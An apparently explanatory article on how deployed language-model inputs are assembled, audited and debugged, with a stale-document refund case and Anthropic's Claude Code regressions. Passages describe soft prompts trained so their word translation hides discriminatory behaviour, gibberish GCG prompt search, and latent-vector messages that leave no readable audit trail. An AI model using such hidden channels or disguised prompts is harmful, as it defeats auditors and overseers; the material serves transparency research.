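# Readable prompts as a means of debugging deployed language-model systems and holding their makers to account

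## What does a deployed language model receive, and who writes it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Companies use these models in chat assistants, customer-service bots, search pages and coding tools, and steer them largely through written text. The model receives rules about tone, descriptions of software it can operate, pages from the company's files and notes about the customer, along with the customer's question. Any text that goes into a language model is called a prompt, whoever or whatever wrote it.

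People can read prompts, unlike most other controls on a machine-learning system. An engineer investigating a wrong answer can check the prompt for mistakes, much as a programmer checks source code. An auditor, a regulator or a court can use the same text to establish what a company instructed its product to do. Both uses require the text the model actually received, which is usually much longer than what the customer sees.

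### Tokens, weights and a single call

Software first splits the text into tokens. A token is often a whole word, though a long or rare word may take several. Every model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so engineers measure text in tokens when they decide what to include.

The model itself consists mainly of weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets them by small adjustments over a very large body of text. A company can then serve millions of customers with the same weights, and what varies from one customer to the next is the input. (Some systems also feed in soft prompts, learned lists of vectors that stand in for words and that nobody can read directly.)

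Write x for the full input, meaning everything the model receives in one call. Write y for the answer, y_t for its t-th token, y_<t for the tokens before that one, and θ for the weights. The probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens:

`p(y | x; θ) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t; θ)`

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose a support bot has already produced "You can return it within", and the next three tokens are "60", "days" and a full stop, with probabilities 0.95, 0.99 and 0.90. The probability of that ending is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.85. Because the software usually draws at random from these probabilities, the same input can produce a different answer on a second run.

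With the weights and settings fixed (the settings control, for example, how often the software picks an unlikely token), facts about this customer on this day can reach the answer only through x. If nobody put the date of purchase into x, the model cannot use it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on how the company behind ChatGPT specifies model behaviour, gives this as one reason for writing explicit policies, saying that the assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, which rarely includes the user's full situation.

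What the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, θ, which are not part of the input. A model trained on the terms and conditions of thousands of shops will have some tendency to put "30 days" after "refunds within", but no line of the input shows that tendency.

The model also conditions on y_<t, the tokens it has already generated. Once "60" is in the answer, every later token depends on it, so a fluent justification in the next sentence is not independent evidence that 60 was right. Some models also generate reasoning before the visible answer, which is part of y_<t too, and the provider may withhold it from everyone outside the company.

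### How software assembles the input

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls the full input the "context". Its *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model, and treats choosing those tokens as a design problem that recurs at every call. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this problem, drawing on more than 1,400 papers. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which one component selects material for the user's query and another shortens the result to fit a token budget before the model runs.

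A typical request starts with standing instructions from the provider, the company that runs the model, though the order and details vary by product. These instructions may include the date, the format of answers and some safety rules. The product's developer adds its own, such as the name of the shop and the tone to use. Together, these instructions form the system prompt.

Tool descriptions come next. A tool is a program the model can call, for instance to look up an order, and its description covers what the tool does and what syntax a call needs. When the model produces a call, ordinary software runs the program, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer input. An agent is a language model running in such a loop, where its own output and the tools' results become later input.

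Much of the text in system prompts is about tools. For *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and sorted their paragraphs by function. About 58% of the words concerned tools and protocols, and about 5% concerned safety policy. They also compared five system prompts published by Anthropic with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text was tool material. These numbers are rough because most of the documents are leaks or reconstructions that the researchers could not verify, and their sorting program agreed with a reference label on only 35 of 48 sample paragraphs.

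The software may then add stored memory (notes from earlier sessions) and retrieved documents, which a search program picks from a collection because they seem to match the question. For example, the internet company Cloudflare sells a search service in which the model receives the user's query, the matching pieces of documents and a system prompt, according to the *System prompt* page of its documentation. If the developer writes no system prompt, the service uses Cloudflare's default. The service can also call a model before the search, with separate instructions, to rewrite the query. One question from a customer can therefore involve two full inputs, and the result of the first affects what goes into the second.

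The rest of the input is the conversation history and the user's latest message. The history may be incomplete, so a user scrolling back through a chat may be reading text that the model no longer receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations to prioritise the newest and most relevant material, and that users may not know this. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise a long history, then continues from the summary and the five most recently opened files.

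### A wrong refund answer

An invented case shows how these parts combine. A camping equipment shop used to give refunds for 60 days after purchase. In January it cut the period to 30 days and published a new returns page, but the old page stayed in the collection that its support bot searches. In March a customer who bought a tent 45 days ago asks about a refund. The bot tells her she can return it because the shop accepts returns for 60 days.

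The full input behind that answer looked like this:

| Part of the input | Who wrote it | What it contains | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | The company that runs the model | Today's date, formatting, safety rules | 180 |
| Developer's instructions | The software firm that built the bot | Be brief and polite; answer policy questions only from the retrieved pages | 420 |
| Tool descriptions | The software firm | How to look up an order or open a ticket | 650 |
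| Stored memory | The model, in an earlier session | The customer prefers email | 60 |
| Retrieved page: returns | Shop staff, two years ago | Refunds within 60 days of purchase | 540 |
| Retrieved page: delivery | Shop staff | Delivery times and charges | 380 |
| Conversation history | The customer and the model | Greetings, an order number, a first reply | 310 |
| Tool result | The shop's order database | One tent, bought 45 days ago | 90 |
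| User's message | The customer | "Can I still send the tent back for a refund?" | 11 |
| **Total** | | | **2,641** |

The user's message is less than 0.5% of the input, and nothing is wrong with it. A reviewer would find no fault in the 600-token system prompt either. Its rule to answer only from the shop's own pages is a sensible precaution against invented policies. Someone who read both the message and the system prompt would still not know where "60 days" came from.

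The number is in the retrieved returns page, and an engineer with the full input can find it in a minute. But she cannot learn from the 2,641 tokens that the period is now 30 days, because the new page never reached the model. To find out why the search picked the old page, she would have to look at the search collection and, if the service rewrote the query, at the input and output of the earlier call that rewrote it.

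Experiments with real documents suggest that the bot's behaviour is ordinary. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gathered 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, 70 of them in the policies of online platforms. They asked a model about each case without any document, kept the questions it answered correctly, and asked those again with an outdated document in the input. The outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model, even with no instruction to trust it. An instruction to follow the document raised those shares to 66% and 75%. So the developer's sensible rule may well have contributed to the wrong refund answer, although nobody could tell that from the rule alone.

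GPT-5.5, a newer and more accurate model, also gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers when Ahmed and colleagues supplied one outdated document. This result probably understates the risk for a small shop, because it covers only questions the model could answer correctly without help. A model is unlikely to have learned one camping shop's current terms in training, so it would have no correct answer of its own when given the old page.

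Those rates apply only once a model has received a stale document, and they don't show how often that happens. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information in retrieval, found that search components picked up outdated passages more than half the time, even when the researchers had them take time into account.

Specifying when guidance stopped applying can help a model answer correctly. In a further test on 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question, not the old document, and the models barely adjusted their answers. When the input also specified when the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The models were choosing between two given answers, which is easier than running a support chat. Still, a line at the top of the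 old returns page, "Applied to purchases before 1 January", would certainly have helped the engineer and probably the bot too.

### Many authors and no common view

At least five parties wrote parts of the refund input, counting the model, which wrote its own notes and replies. Providers handle conflicts among them by ranking instructions. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's fixed "root" rules first, then system-level rules that OpenAI can vary by product or type of user, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions, and last, default guidelines that context by itself can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so the model should ignore commands inside them unless a higher-ranked instruction allows it to follow them. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* lists no change to these levels.

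*Position is Power* (2025) calls the arrangement a supply chain of prompts. In its example, the provider's prompt asks for a helpful assistant and a deployer's prompt narrows that to healthy recipes, all before the user types anything. Users can often add standing preferences too, but *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that these rank below platform and developer instructions, which users can neither inspect nor change.

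The ranking would not have caught the refund error, because it settles which of two conflicting commands should win. The old returns page contains a false statement of fact, not a command, and the developer had instructed the model to use it.

No one involved ordinarily has a reason to read the whole input. The customer sees her own messages and the replies. The shop's staff know their returns page but may never have seen the bot's instructions. The software firm wrote those instructions but may not have seen the provider's. The Model Spec acknowledges that developers may be unaware of system messages that OpenAI inserts, and in August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found signs of such a hidden prompt in GPT-5. The provider's machines process every token, but its employees have no reason to know when a camping shop changed its terms. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh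 (2026) call the layers a "prompt stack" and observe that a model's output can reflect instructions from several actors who cannot fully see each other's constraints.

Parts of a prompt can contradict each other even when they all come from one company. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that staff who read transcripts of their own use of Claude Code found contradictory directions within single requests, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The text came from the system prompt, the users' requests and separate files of guidance. Each direction made sense in its original context, and the contradiction appeared only when software combined them into one request.

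A developer who wants the joined text has to record it. Cloudflare's service logs model inputs and outputs, including the system prompt in use. The engineer at the software firm would open such a stored record of a run, called a trace, to investigate the tent.

### Visibility, explanation and accountability

People often use "transparency" to mean seeing a model's input, understanding why the model responded as it did, or being able to make someone answer for the result. The refund case shows that these are three different things.

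Visibility means being able to read everything the model receives. The engineer has it when she can read all 2,641 tokens, but the customer lacks it because she can read only her handful of messages.

Reading the input is not enough to explain the answer. The 60-day sentence is the obvious candidate, since the answer repeats its number, but the model might have produced "60" without it, perhaps from an earlier reply in the history or from its training. To find out, the engineer could delete the returns page from the input, run the call several times and see whether the answer changes. If it does, she has good evidence that the page affected the answer, although she still doesn't know what happened inside the model.

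Accountability means that a person or organisation has to justify the outcome to the customer or an authority, and either put it right or face the consequences. This can happen without visibility. The shop might look at the customer's screenshot, apologise and pay the refund without anyone opening a log. A journalist who obtained the full input could publish it and still have no power to make the shop pay.

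Laws and policies that focus on prompts tend to combine these steps. Neumann and colleagues identify two assumptions behind them. The first is that a system's standing instructions reveal what its makers intend it to do, and the second is that writing a constraint into those instructions makes the system follow it. Their review of 287 papers found contradictory claims about how well such instructions work. Even when both assumptions hold, such policies may not prevent wrong answers. In the tent case, the developer's intention was clear from the text and the model followed it exactly, but the customer still got a wrong answer.

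Suppose the engineer has the full input and has confirmed by experiment that the old page caused the error. The shop's staff left the page in the collection. The software firm built a search that ignored dates and told the model to rely on whatever the search returned. Whether the shop or the firm owes the customer the money depends on their contract and on consumer law, neither of which is in the prompt.

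## Do prompts have to be readable by people?

The engineer in the refund case could find the 60-day sentence because every part of the input was English text. But a language model computes on lists of numbers, and text is only one way to supply them. Developers write prompts in ordinary language because it suits the people who write and check them. Researchers have built several alternatives, some of which work as well as text or better.

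### Vectors in place of words

Before a model processes a token, software replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers fixed during training. The table that pairs tokens with vectors is part of the weights, and every later step uses only the vectors. A developer with direct access to the model can therefore skip the table and insert vectors that match no token. In soft prompting, developers train such vectors and place them ahead of the user's text.

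Nobody chooses the numbers by hand. Suppose the camping shop has several thousand customer reviews, each marked positive or negative, and wants a model to sort new ones. The software starts with 20 vectors, filled with random numbers or copied from the vectors of common words. It puts them in front of the vectors for one review, runs the model and records the probability of the correct label. Then it calculates, for every number in the 20 vectors, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have made the correct label more likely, and moves each number a little in the better direction. This procedure is gradient descent. With P for the soft prompt, X for the review's vectors, y for the correct label and η for the size of the step, one round looks like this:

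`P ← P − η ∇_P [−log p(y | P, X; θ)]`

The weights θ stay fixed, and only P changes. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) ran 30,000 rounds of 32 examples each for every task.

The largest model tested, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights, used vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of 20 vectors contains 81,920 numbers. A text prompt of similar length is 20 words, which anyone can read in a few seconds. The soft prompt would fill 164 pages at 500 numbers to a page, and nobody could learn what it does by reading them.

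Engineers accept this because soft prompts can perform very well. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, Lester and colleagues' soft prompts matched the results of retraining all 11 billion weights for each task. They also beat text prompts on GPT-3, a model 16 times larger, by a wide margin. The GPT-3 comparison favours soft prompts, which learned from each task's whole training set, while a text prompt has room for only a few examples. Soft prompts also let a company store one model and load a small file for each task. The guide *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) notes that the added vectors require extra computation on each call.

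### Translating a soft prompt back into words

An obvious way to inspect a soft prompt is to look up the word whose vector lies closest to each learned vector. When Lester and colleagues tried this, they found that the five words nearest to a single vector often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". About a fifth of the questions in one question-answering test concerned nature or science, and prompts for that test had many neighbours like "science" and "technology". But the words did not form anything like an instruction when read in order.

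Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this kind of translation can be badly misleading. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks, including sorting news by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. During training they added a penalty that pulled the vectors towards a text of their own choosing:

`total loss = task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text`

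The number γ sets how much the penalty counts. They used 62 chosen texts, 32 of them instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 of them sentences drawn at random from a large collection. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the penalty.

On four of the five tasks, the nearest-word translation overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or more on average, and accuracy fell by 2% or less relative to the unrestricted prompts. On film reviews, for example, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. The exception was TREC, a task that involves classifying questions by the type of answer they need, where the overlap was only 86%. One of the prompts translated perfectly into an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet it made the model sort news articles with 89.2% accuracy. Another translated into a line of computer code,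 and with it the model rated film reviews on a five-point scale about as well as with an unrestricted prompt.

This is possible because the nearest-word rule divides the space of vectors into regions, one for each word. Each region contains infinitely many points that translate to the same word, but the model can respond to them differently. The vectors enter before the first layer, so a small difference between two points can grow into a large one as it passes through the network. Khashabi and colleagues found that the trick worked less well with very short prompts, and at four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%. It worked better on larger models. The loss of accuracy on film reviews shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, although even the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, is tiny by current standards.

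The researchers deliberately trained their prompts to translate badly, so the experiment does not show that every nearest-word translation is false. It does show that an auditor cannot use the translation to tell an honest prompt from a rigged one. Accuracy does not distinguish them either, because it fell by about the same amount, roughly 1.5% on average, when the researchers trained prompts to translate into accurate descriptions of the tasks. They describe a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking résumés that disadvantages a minority group. The company reassures its customers with a translation that reads like a harmless description of the software's task, and customers who try the prompt on a few résumés might not notice anything wrong.

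A later method has the model itself describe the soft prompt. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, first run the model on the soft prompt and save the vectors that one layer computes. They then run the model on a text that lists several tasks with descriptions and ends in a row of placeholders. Partway through this run, they replace the placeholders' internal vectors with the saved ones, and the model continues the pattern by describing one more task. For a soft prompt used to classify film reviews, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

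They tested the method on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and compared each description with a set of reference descriptions. The best scored 0.8 to 0.9 on a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, and named every category in the task. Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate, and were often vague early in training. The researchers left TREC out of these scores because its prompts and descriptions were poor.

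The method also helped with debugging. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI occur unusually often with one of the answers, so a model can learn to guess from the word alone. The researchers asked the model which features the task relied on, again putting the soft prompt's vectors in the placeholders, and counted these telltale words in its replies. The words appeared more often from the start of training, while the counts for other words fell slightly. When a reply contained a telltale word, the model also tended to choose the matching answer too often. If 65% of the examples with "outside" had the answer "entailment" and the model chose it for 70%, the researchers counted a bias of five points. When replies contained no telltale words, the average bias was close to zero.

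That gives an engineer a useful lead, but the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not edit a description and test whether the behaviour changed. They also trained their prompts in the ordinary way, so the result doesn't settle the résumé case, where a seller might train a prompt to produce a reassuring description under this method too.

### Why automatic search produces gibberish

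Restricting the search to real tokens produces text, but people may not be able to read it. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common method, starts with a string, uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would help, tries a batch of them and keeps the one with the best score. After many rounds the string usually performs well, but it often looks like a mixture of word fragments, foreign words and punctuation.

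A search that scores prompts only by their effect on the output gives no credit for good English. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible strings of ten tokens, and only a tiny share of them are sentences a person might write. If many strings produce the desired output, the search will probably end on one that a person would be unlikely to write.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measured how far effect and readability can separate. They took an ordinary prompt p*, generated 100 outputs from it and searched for another prompt p that made those same outputs as likely as possible. To compare the two, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they estimated as the average gap between the log-probabilities that each prompt gives to the outputs d:

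`D(p* ‖ p) = average over d of [log p(d | p*) − log p(d | p)]`

A divergence of zero means the two prompts produce the same outputs with the same probabilities. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. To get a readable prompt for comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 outputs and asked it to guess the prompt. It suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" A person would call this much closer in meaning to the original, but its divergence was 19.4.

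Across 100 prompts on the Vicuna model, a search that started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt ended closer to the original than the guess in 92 cases. A search that started from arbitrary tokens beat the guess in only 54, so readable text was a good starting point even when the search later made it unreadable.

Some real words survive in the aeration example, but the apparent junk in garbled prompts also affects the model's outputs. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown word, which generally changed the outputs more for the garbled prompts than for the originals. An auditor who deleted the apparent junk to make a prompt readable could therefore change the behavior they were trying to examine.

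### Methods that keep prompts readable

If the score causes the problem, a natural remedy is to add readability to it. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) does this with FluentPrompt, whose score combines success at the task with fluency, meaning the probability the model assigns to the prompt's text. The method adjusts vectors by gradient descent, adds a little random noise so that repeated searches find different prompts, and moves each vector to the nearest real token after every step.

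They tested five-token prompts on GPT-2 Large. The accuracy of the best prompts, in per cent, was:

| Task | No added prompt | Search without fluency | FluentPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.5 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.8 | 82.2 | 83.1 |
| News topics | 49.7 | 69.3 | 71.1 |

The best readable prompt for film reviews was `Kubrick, "The Shining`, which does not look like an instruction to judge a review. Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, was 13.1, compared with more than a million for the gibberish prompt that did equally well. Some of the other "readable" prompts were hardly readable, such as the best one for news, "netflix/genre/netflix", which had a perplexity of 281.

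Making prompts readable barely reduced accuracy here. With ten-token prompts, adding fluency to the score raised average accuracy from 87.6% to 88.9% on film reviews and from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon reviews. Shi and colleagues picked the weight on fluency from five candidates, which slightly inflates the results for fluent prompts, but the Amazon gain is too large for that to explain much of it.

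Melamed and colleagues had less success with the same idea. When they rewarded fluency, their prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the originals less closely. Limiting the search to common English tokens did not significantly improve the match. This may be because their goal was different. Many prompts can push a model towards the right one of two labels, so a search can reject unreadable prompts and still find one that works, but far fewer prompts will reproduce the whole range of answers that a particular prompt produces.

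Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, treat gibberish as the result of an incomplete question. A search for the prompt q that makes an answer a most likely considers only p(a | q). Bayes' rule gives the probability of a prompt in light of the answer, which also depends on how plausible the prompt was to begin with:

`p(q | a) ∝ p(a | q) × p(q)`

The last factor, the prior, is close to zero for gibberish. The method draws samples from this distribution. It starts with a question from a model trained to generate text backwards, from answer to question, and then repeatedly proposes to replace, insert or delete a token. It accepts or rejects each change by a fixed rule that favours changes that raise the product of the two factors.

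The researchers tested BayesPrompt and other methods on recovering questions from their answers for 371 pairs, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. BayesPrompt's prompts were the most fluent, and the model's confidence in the answer was slightly lower with them than with the original questions. Prompts from GCG without a prior made the model much more confident than the originals did, but were barely fluent. A language model judge preferred the BayesPrompt question in 329 of the 371 pairs. However, the researchers had told the judge to consider naturalness and non-English characters, and the rival methods had started from random tokens. When GCG was given the same prior and starting questions as BayesPrompt, it came close to BayesPrompt on both fluency and confidence.

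The examples are less impressive than the scores. For the answer "Roger Federer", the method produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". When the original answer was the Triple Entente and the Allied Powers, it produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", to which the model answered "France". People can read these prompts, but an engineer would not want to maintain them. Nando Tezoh and colleagues say that the method would work unchanged on much larger models, but they have not yet tried it on them.

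### Models that exchange internal states

Most of this research concerns prompts prepared in advance. In systems with several agents, much of each model's input comes from other models, and researchers are now replacing that text too.

Suppose the camping shop's bot has two agents, one that searches the shop's pages and one that writes to the customer. In the usual design, the search agent sends a message such as "Refunds are available for 60 days", and the software adds it to the writing agent's input. Liu (2026) observes in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of the alternatives, that such messages also serve as an audit log and a place to look for bugs. But they take time, because the sender must generate them token by token and the receiver must process them again. They can also leave out information, such as how uncertain the sender was.

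*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a system in which the sender passes on vectors from its last layer. The software inserts them between two markers in the receiver's input, where the words of a message would have gone. Other systems use the key-value cache. As a model processes text, each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token, and the calculations for later tokens use these stored vectors rather than the original words. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), software can therefore join the sender's cache to the cache for the receiver's system prompt, and the receiver starts generating from there. Copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation between them, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains.

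In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) report an exchange 8.5 times faster than text, with more accurate answers, although they call their experiments early. Exchanging caches is not always faster, because a cache grows with the length of the input and the number of layers. Liu notes that moving a full cache can take longer than the computation it saves.

These systems seem to be confined to research so far. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) states that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate only through natural language, and Rossi and colleagues also describe today's agents as communicating by text. Both statements are background remarks in technical papers and aren't based on surveys of companies, so they don't rule out private use.

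How much an auditor can still read depends on where the cache came from. If the search agent only processed the old returns page, its cache has an entry for each token of that page, and an auditor with a copy of the agent's input can still read the 60-day sentence. Some systems also let the sender take "latent steps", which add to the cache without generating any words. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) points out that such a step has no token ID and exists only as a continuous vector. If the search agent combined several pages into a mistaken conclusion during those steps, no log would contain that conclusion as a sentence.

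The auditor could still store the vectors, run the writing agent with and without them, and learn that the message caused the wrong answer, but she could not read what was wrong with it. Liu suggests that vectors suit intermediate messages that the user does not need to see, but in the refund case the engineer found the fault in an intermediate text. Liu also warns that outdated or malicious vectors, or vectors from another customer's session, can affect later answers without leaving a readable trace.

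Some researchers are working on partial replacements for the lost text. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark for checking that nobody has altered a cache sent between agents, although an unaltered cache can still contain a mistake. *Draft-KV* (2026) describes a system that is first trained so that text can be reconstructed from its messages, and then learns to use those messages for a task. For settings that need strict auditing, Liu recommends sending a short readable message with the vectors and binding the two together cryptographically. The binding would prove which message was sent with which vectors, but not that the two mean the same thing. Liu lists tests of that agreement as future work.

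## How do engineers trace a fault to the prompt?

An engineer who suspects that a passage, such as the 60-day sentence in the tent case, caused the fault has to change the input and run the model again to confirm the suspicion. Most of the difficulty is in making the comparison fair.

### From a complaint to a cause

The engineer at the software firm starts by capturing the full input from the failed chat exactly as the model received it, with the customer's details filled in and the retrieved pages added. She also needs the model's version and the settings for the call, because the same text can produce different answers under different settings.

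The engineer then replays the input 20 times, because the software picks tokens at random and she would learn little from a single run. If 19 of the 20 answers give the faulty figure of 60 days, she can reproduce the fault and has a rate to compare later runs against. If only one does, either the customer got an unlikely answer or the stored input is missing something.

Agents are harder to replay. Their tools act on real systems, so a second run could open a second support ticket. The engineer can feed the model the recorded tool results instead, but only while the model makes the same calls as before. If a changed input leads it to look up a different order, there is no recorded result to give it.

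In the tent case, the engineer would next learn more by comparing the faulty chat with one from March in which the bot correctly gave 30 days. If the two inputs differ mainly in which returns page the search supplied, that page is a likely cause of the error. Programmers usually look for what has changed since the last good version, but that would mislead her here, because the shop changed its rule and nobody changed the prompt. The same input would have produced the same answer in December, when that answer was correct.

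To test it, she changes that page and leaves the other 2,101 tokens alone. Deleting the page shows whether the answer depended on it, but she has to swap in the new page to learn whether that would fix the fault, since a bot with no returns page might just apologise and open a ticket. If she also rewrote the developer's instructions, she couldn't tell which change had helped.

The last step is to try the repair on a test set, a collection of questions with known acceptable answers. Suppose the engineer makes the search ignore every page more than a year old. That excludes the old returns page, but it may also exclude a three-year-old guide to tent repairs that is still accurate. She will notice only if she runs the old and new versions on a few hundred other questions.

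### What developers ask about their prompts

In practice the work is often less orderly. For *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 developers change prompts in their own projects, and surveyed 50, including those 8. They listed 50 questions that developers ask when they change a prompt. They also reviewed 72 research and commercial tools to see which of these questions the tools help answer, and last added tools to the review in October 2026.

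The table lists the five questions that came up most often and three others that matter for debugging. The first two columns give the percentage of raters who said the question arises often or always, and the percentage who said a tool for answering it would be very or extremely helpful.

| Question | Frequent | Helpful | Does any tool address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which other prompts do a similar job? | 100 | 87 | Yes |
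| Which other parts of the prompt relate to this part? | 92 | 80 | No |
| Which code does this part of the prompt depend on? | 91 | 83 | No |
| How representative are the test examples? | 90 | 90 | No |
| Which examples or context went into this run? | 90 | 76 | Yes |
| Which part of the text might have caused the behaviour? | 88 | 85 | Yes |
| Which version is best overall? | 86 | 100 | Yes |
| Which part of a change might have caused the behaviour? | 67 | 90 | No |

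Developers rated a question only if they had already called the broader task frequent or helpful, so these percentages don't cover everyone surveyed. Only 28% of respondents often look for similar prompts, which makes the 100% in the first row much less striking. Several figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its table, usually by a few points.

No tool in the sample addressed 16 of the 50 questions. One of those 16 is about code, which matters because programs assemble much of the input and can introduce faults. One participant spent over 55 minutes of a session studying the code that built the input for a coding agent. Another participant's agent played a video game badly because the code was passing it hidden levels. Those levels appeared in the full input, but a developer could read the prompt's fixed text for a long time without finding the error.

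Even where tools existed, the participants mostly worked by hand. One pasted results into a spreadsheet after every change and said this "would just be insane" with 100 versions. Another worried about having run the wrong version of the prompt. Liang and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and a panel from the software company JetBrains. The eight people they watched were all graduate students, so the exact ranking of the questions may not hold for other developers.

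An engineer can answer the last question in the table without special tools by undoing the parts of a change one at a time and measuring the result. A case from 2026 suggests that this takes many runs.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model.

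On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. The company restored the old setting on 7 April after users said they would rather wait.

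The second change came on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that later turns include the reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn. The model went on editing files with less and less record of its reasons for earlier edits, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

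Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test all missed the bug. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic describes resumed sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he prompts more in such sessions than in new ones.

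The third fault was in the system prompt. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so on 16 April the company released it with a line telling it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. xAI had also used ablation on its chatbot Grok in July 2025.

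A reader of the system prompt could have seen only the length limit, and would have had little reason to object to it, because it looks like a reasonable request for brevity with an exception for tasks that need more detail. Anthropic also says that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so a reviewer who considered it alone might have been right to approve it.

Detecting the loss of reasoning required the full input, because the system prompt stayed the same. Anyone who compared the full inputs for two successive turns would have seen the earlier reasoning disappear. The place where the inputs were recorded also mattered, because Claude Code's requests included an instruction for Anthropic's servers to discard the older reasoning. A log made on the user's computer might therefore contain both that instruction and the text that the model never received.

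The effort setting was in neither text because Claude Code sends it to Anthropic's servers as a separate parameter. An engineer who had stored the full input text but not this parameter could have replayed a bad session at high effort and concluded that nothing was wrong.

The timing of the faults made them harder to diagnose. From 26 March to 7 April the first two were both active, and they affected different sets of sessions. From 10 to 16 April none of the three was active. Anthropic says it couldn't easily tell the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and that at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems. Some staff were using a different build from the one customers had.

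People outside the company could see symptoms but not identify the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 stored session files, in which the agent increasingly edited code before researching it. The article also repeats a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and reported better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the script targeted all five habits at once and the article describes no controlled comparison.

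Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to continue the line-by-line ablations, which remove lines to measure their effect, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

### How many runs does a small drop take?

Anthropic did not say how many runs the 3% figure came from, what the score was before the drop, or whether the drop was three percentage points. Tests can easily miss a change of this size, as an invented example shows.

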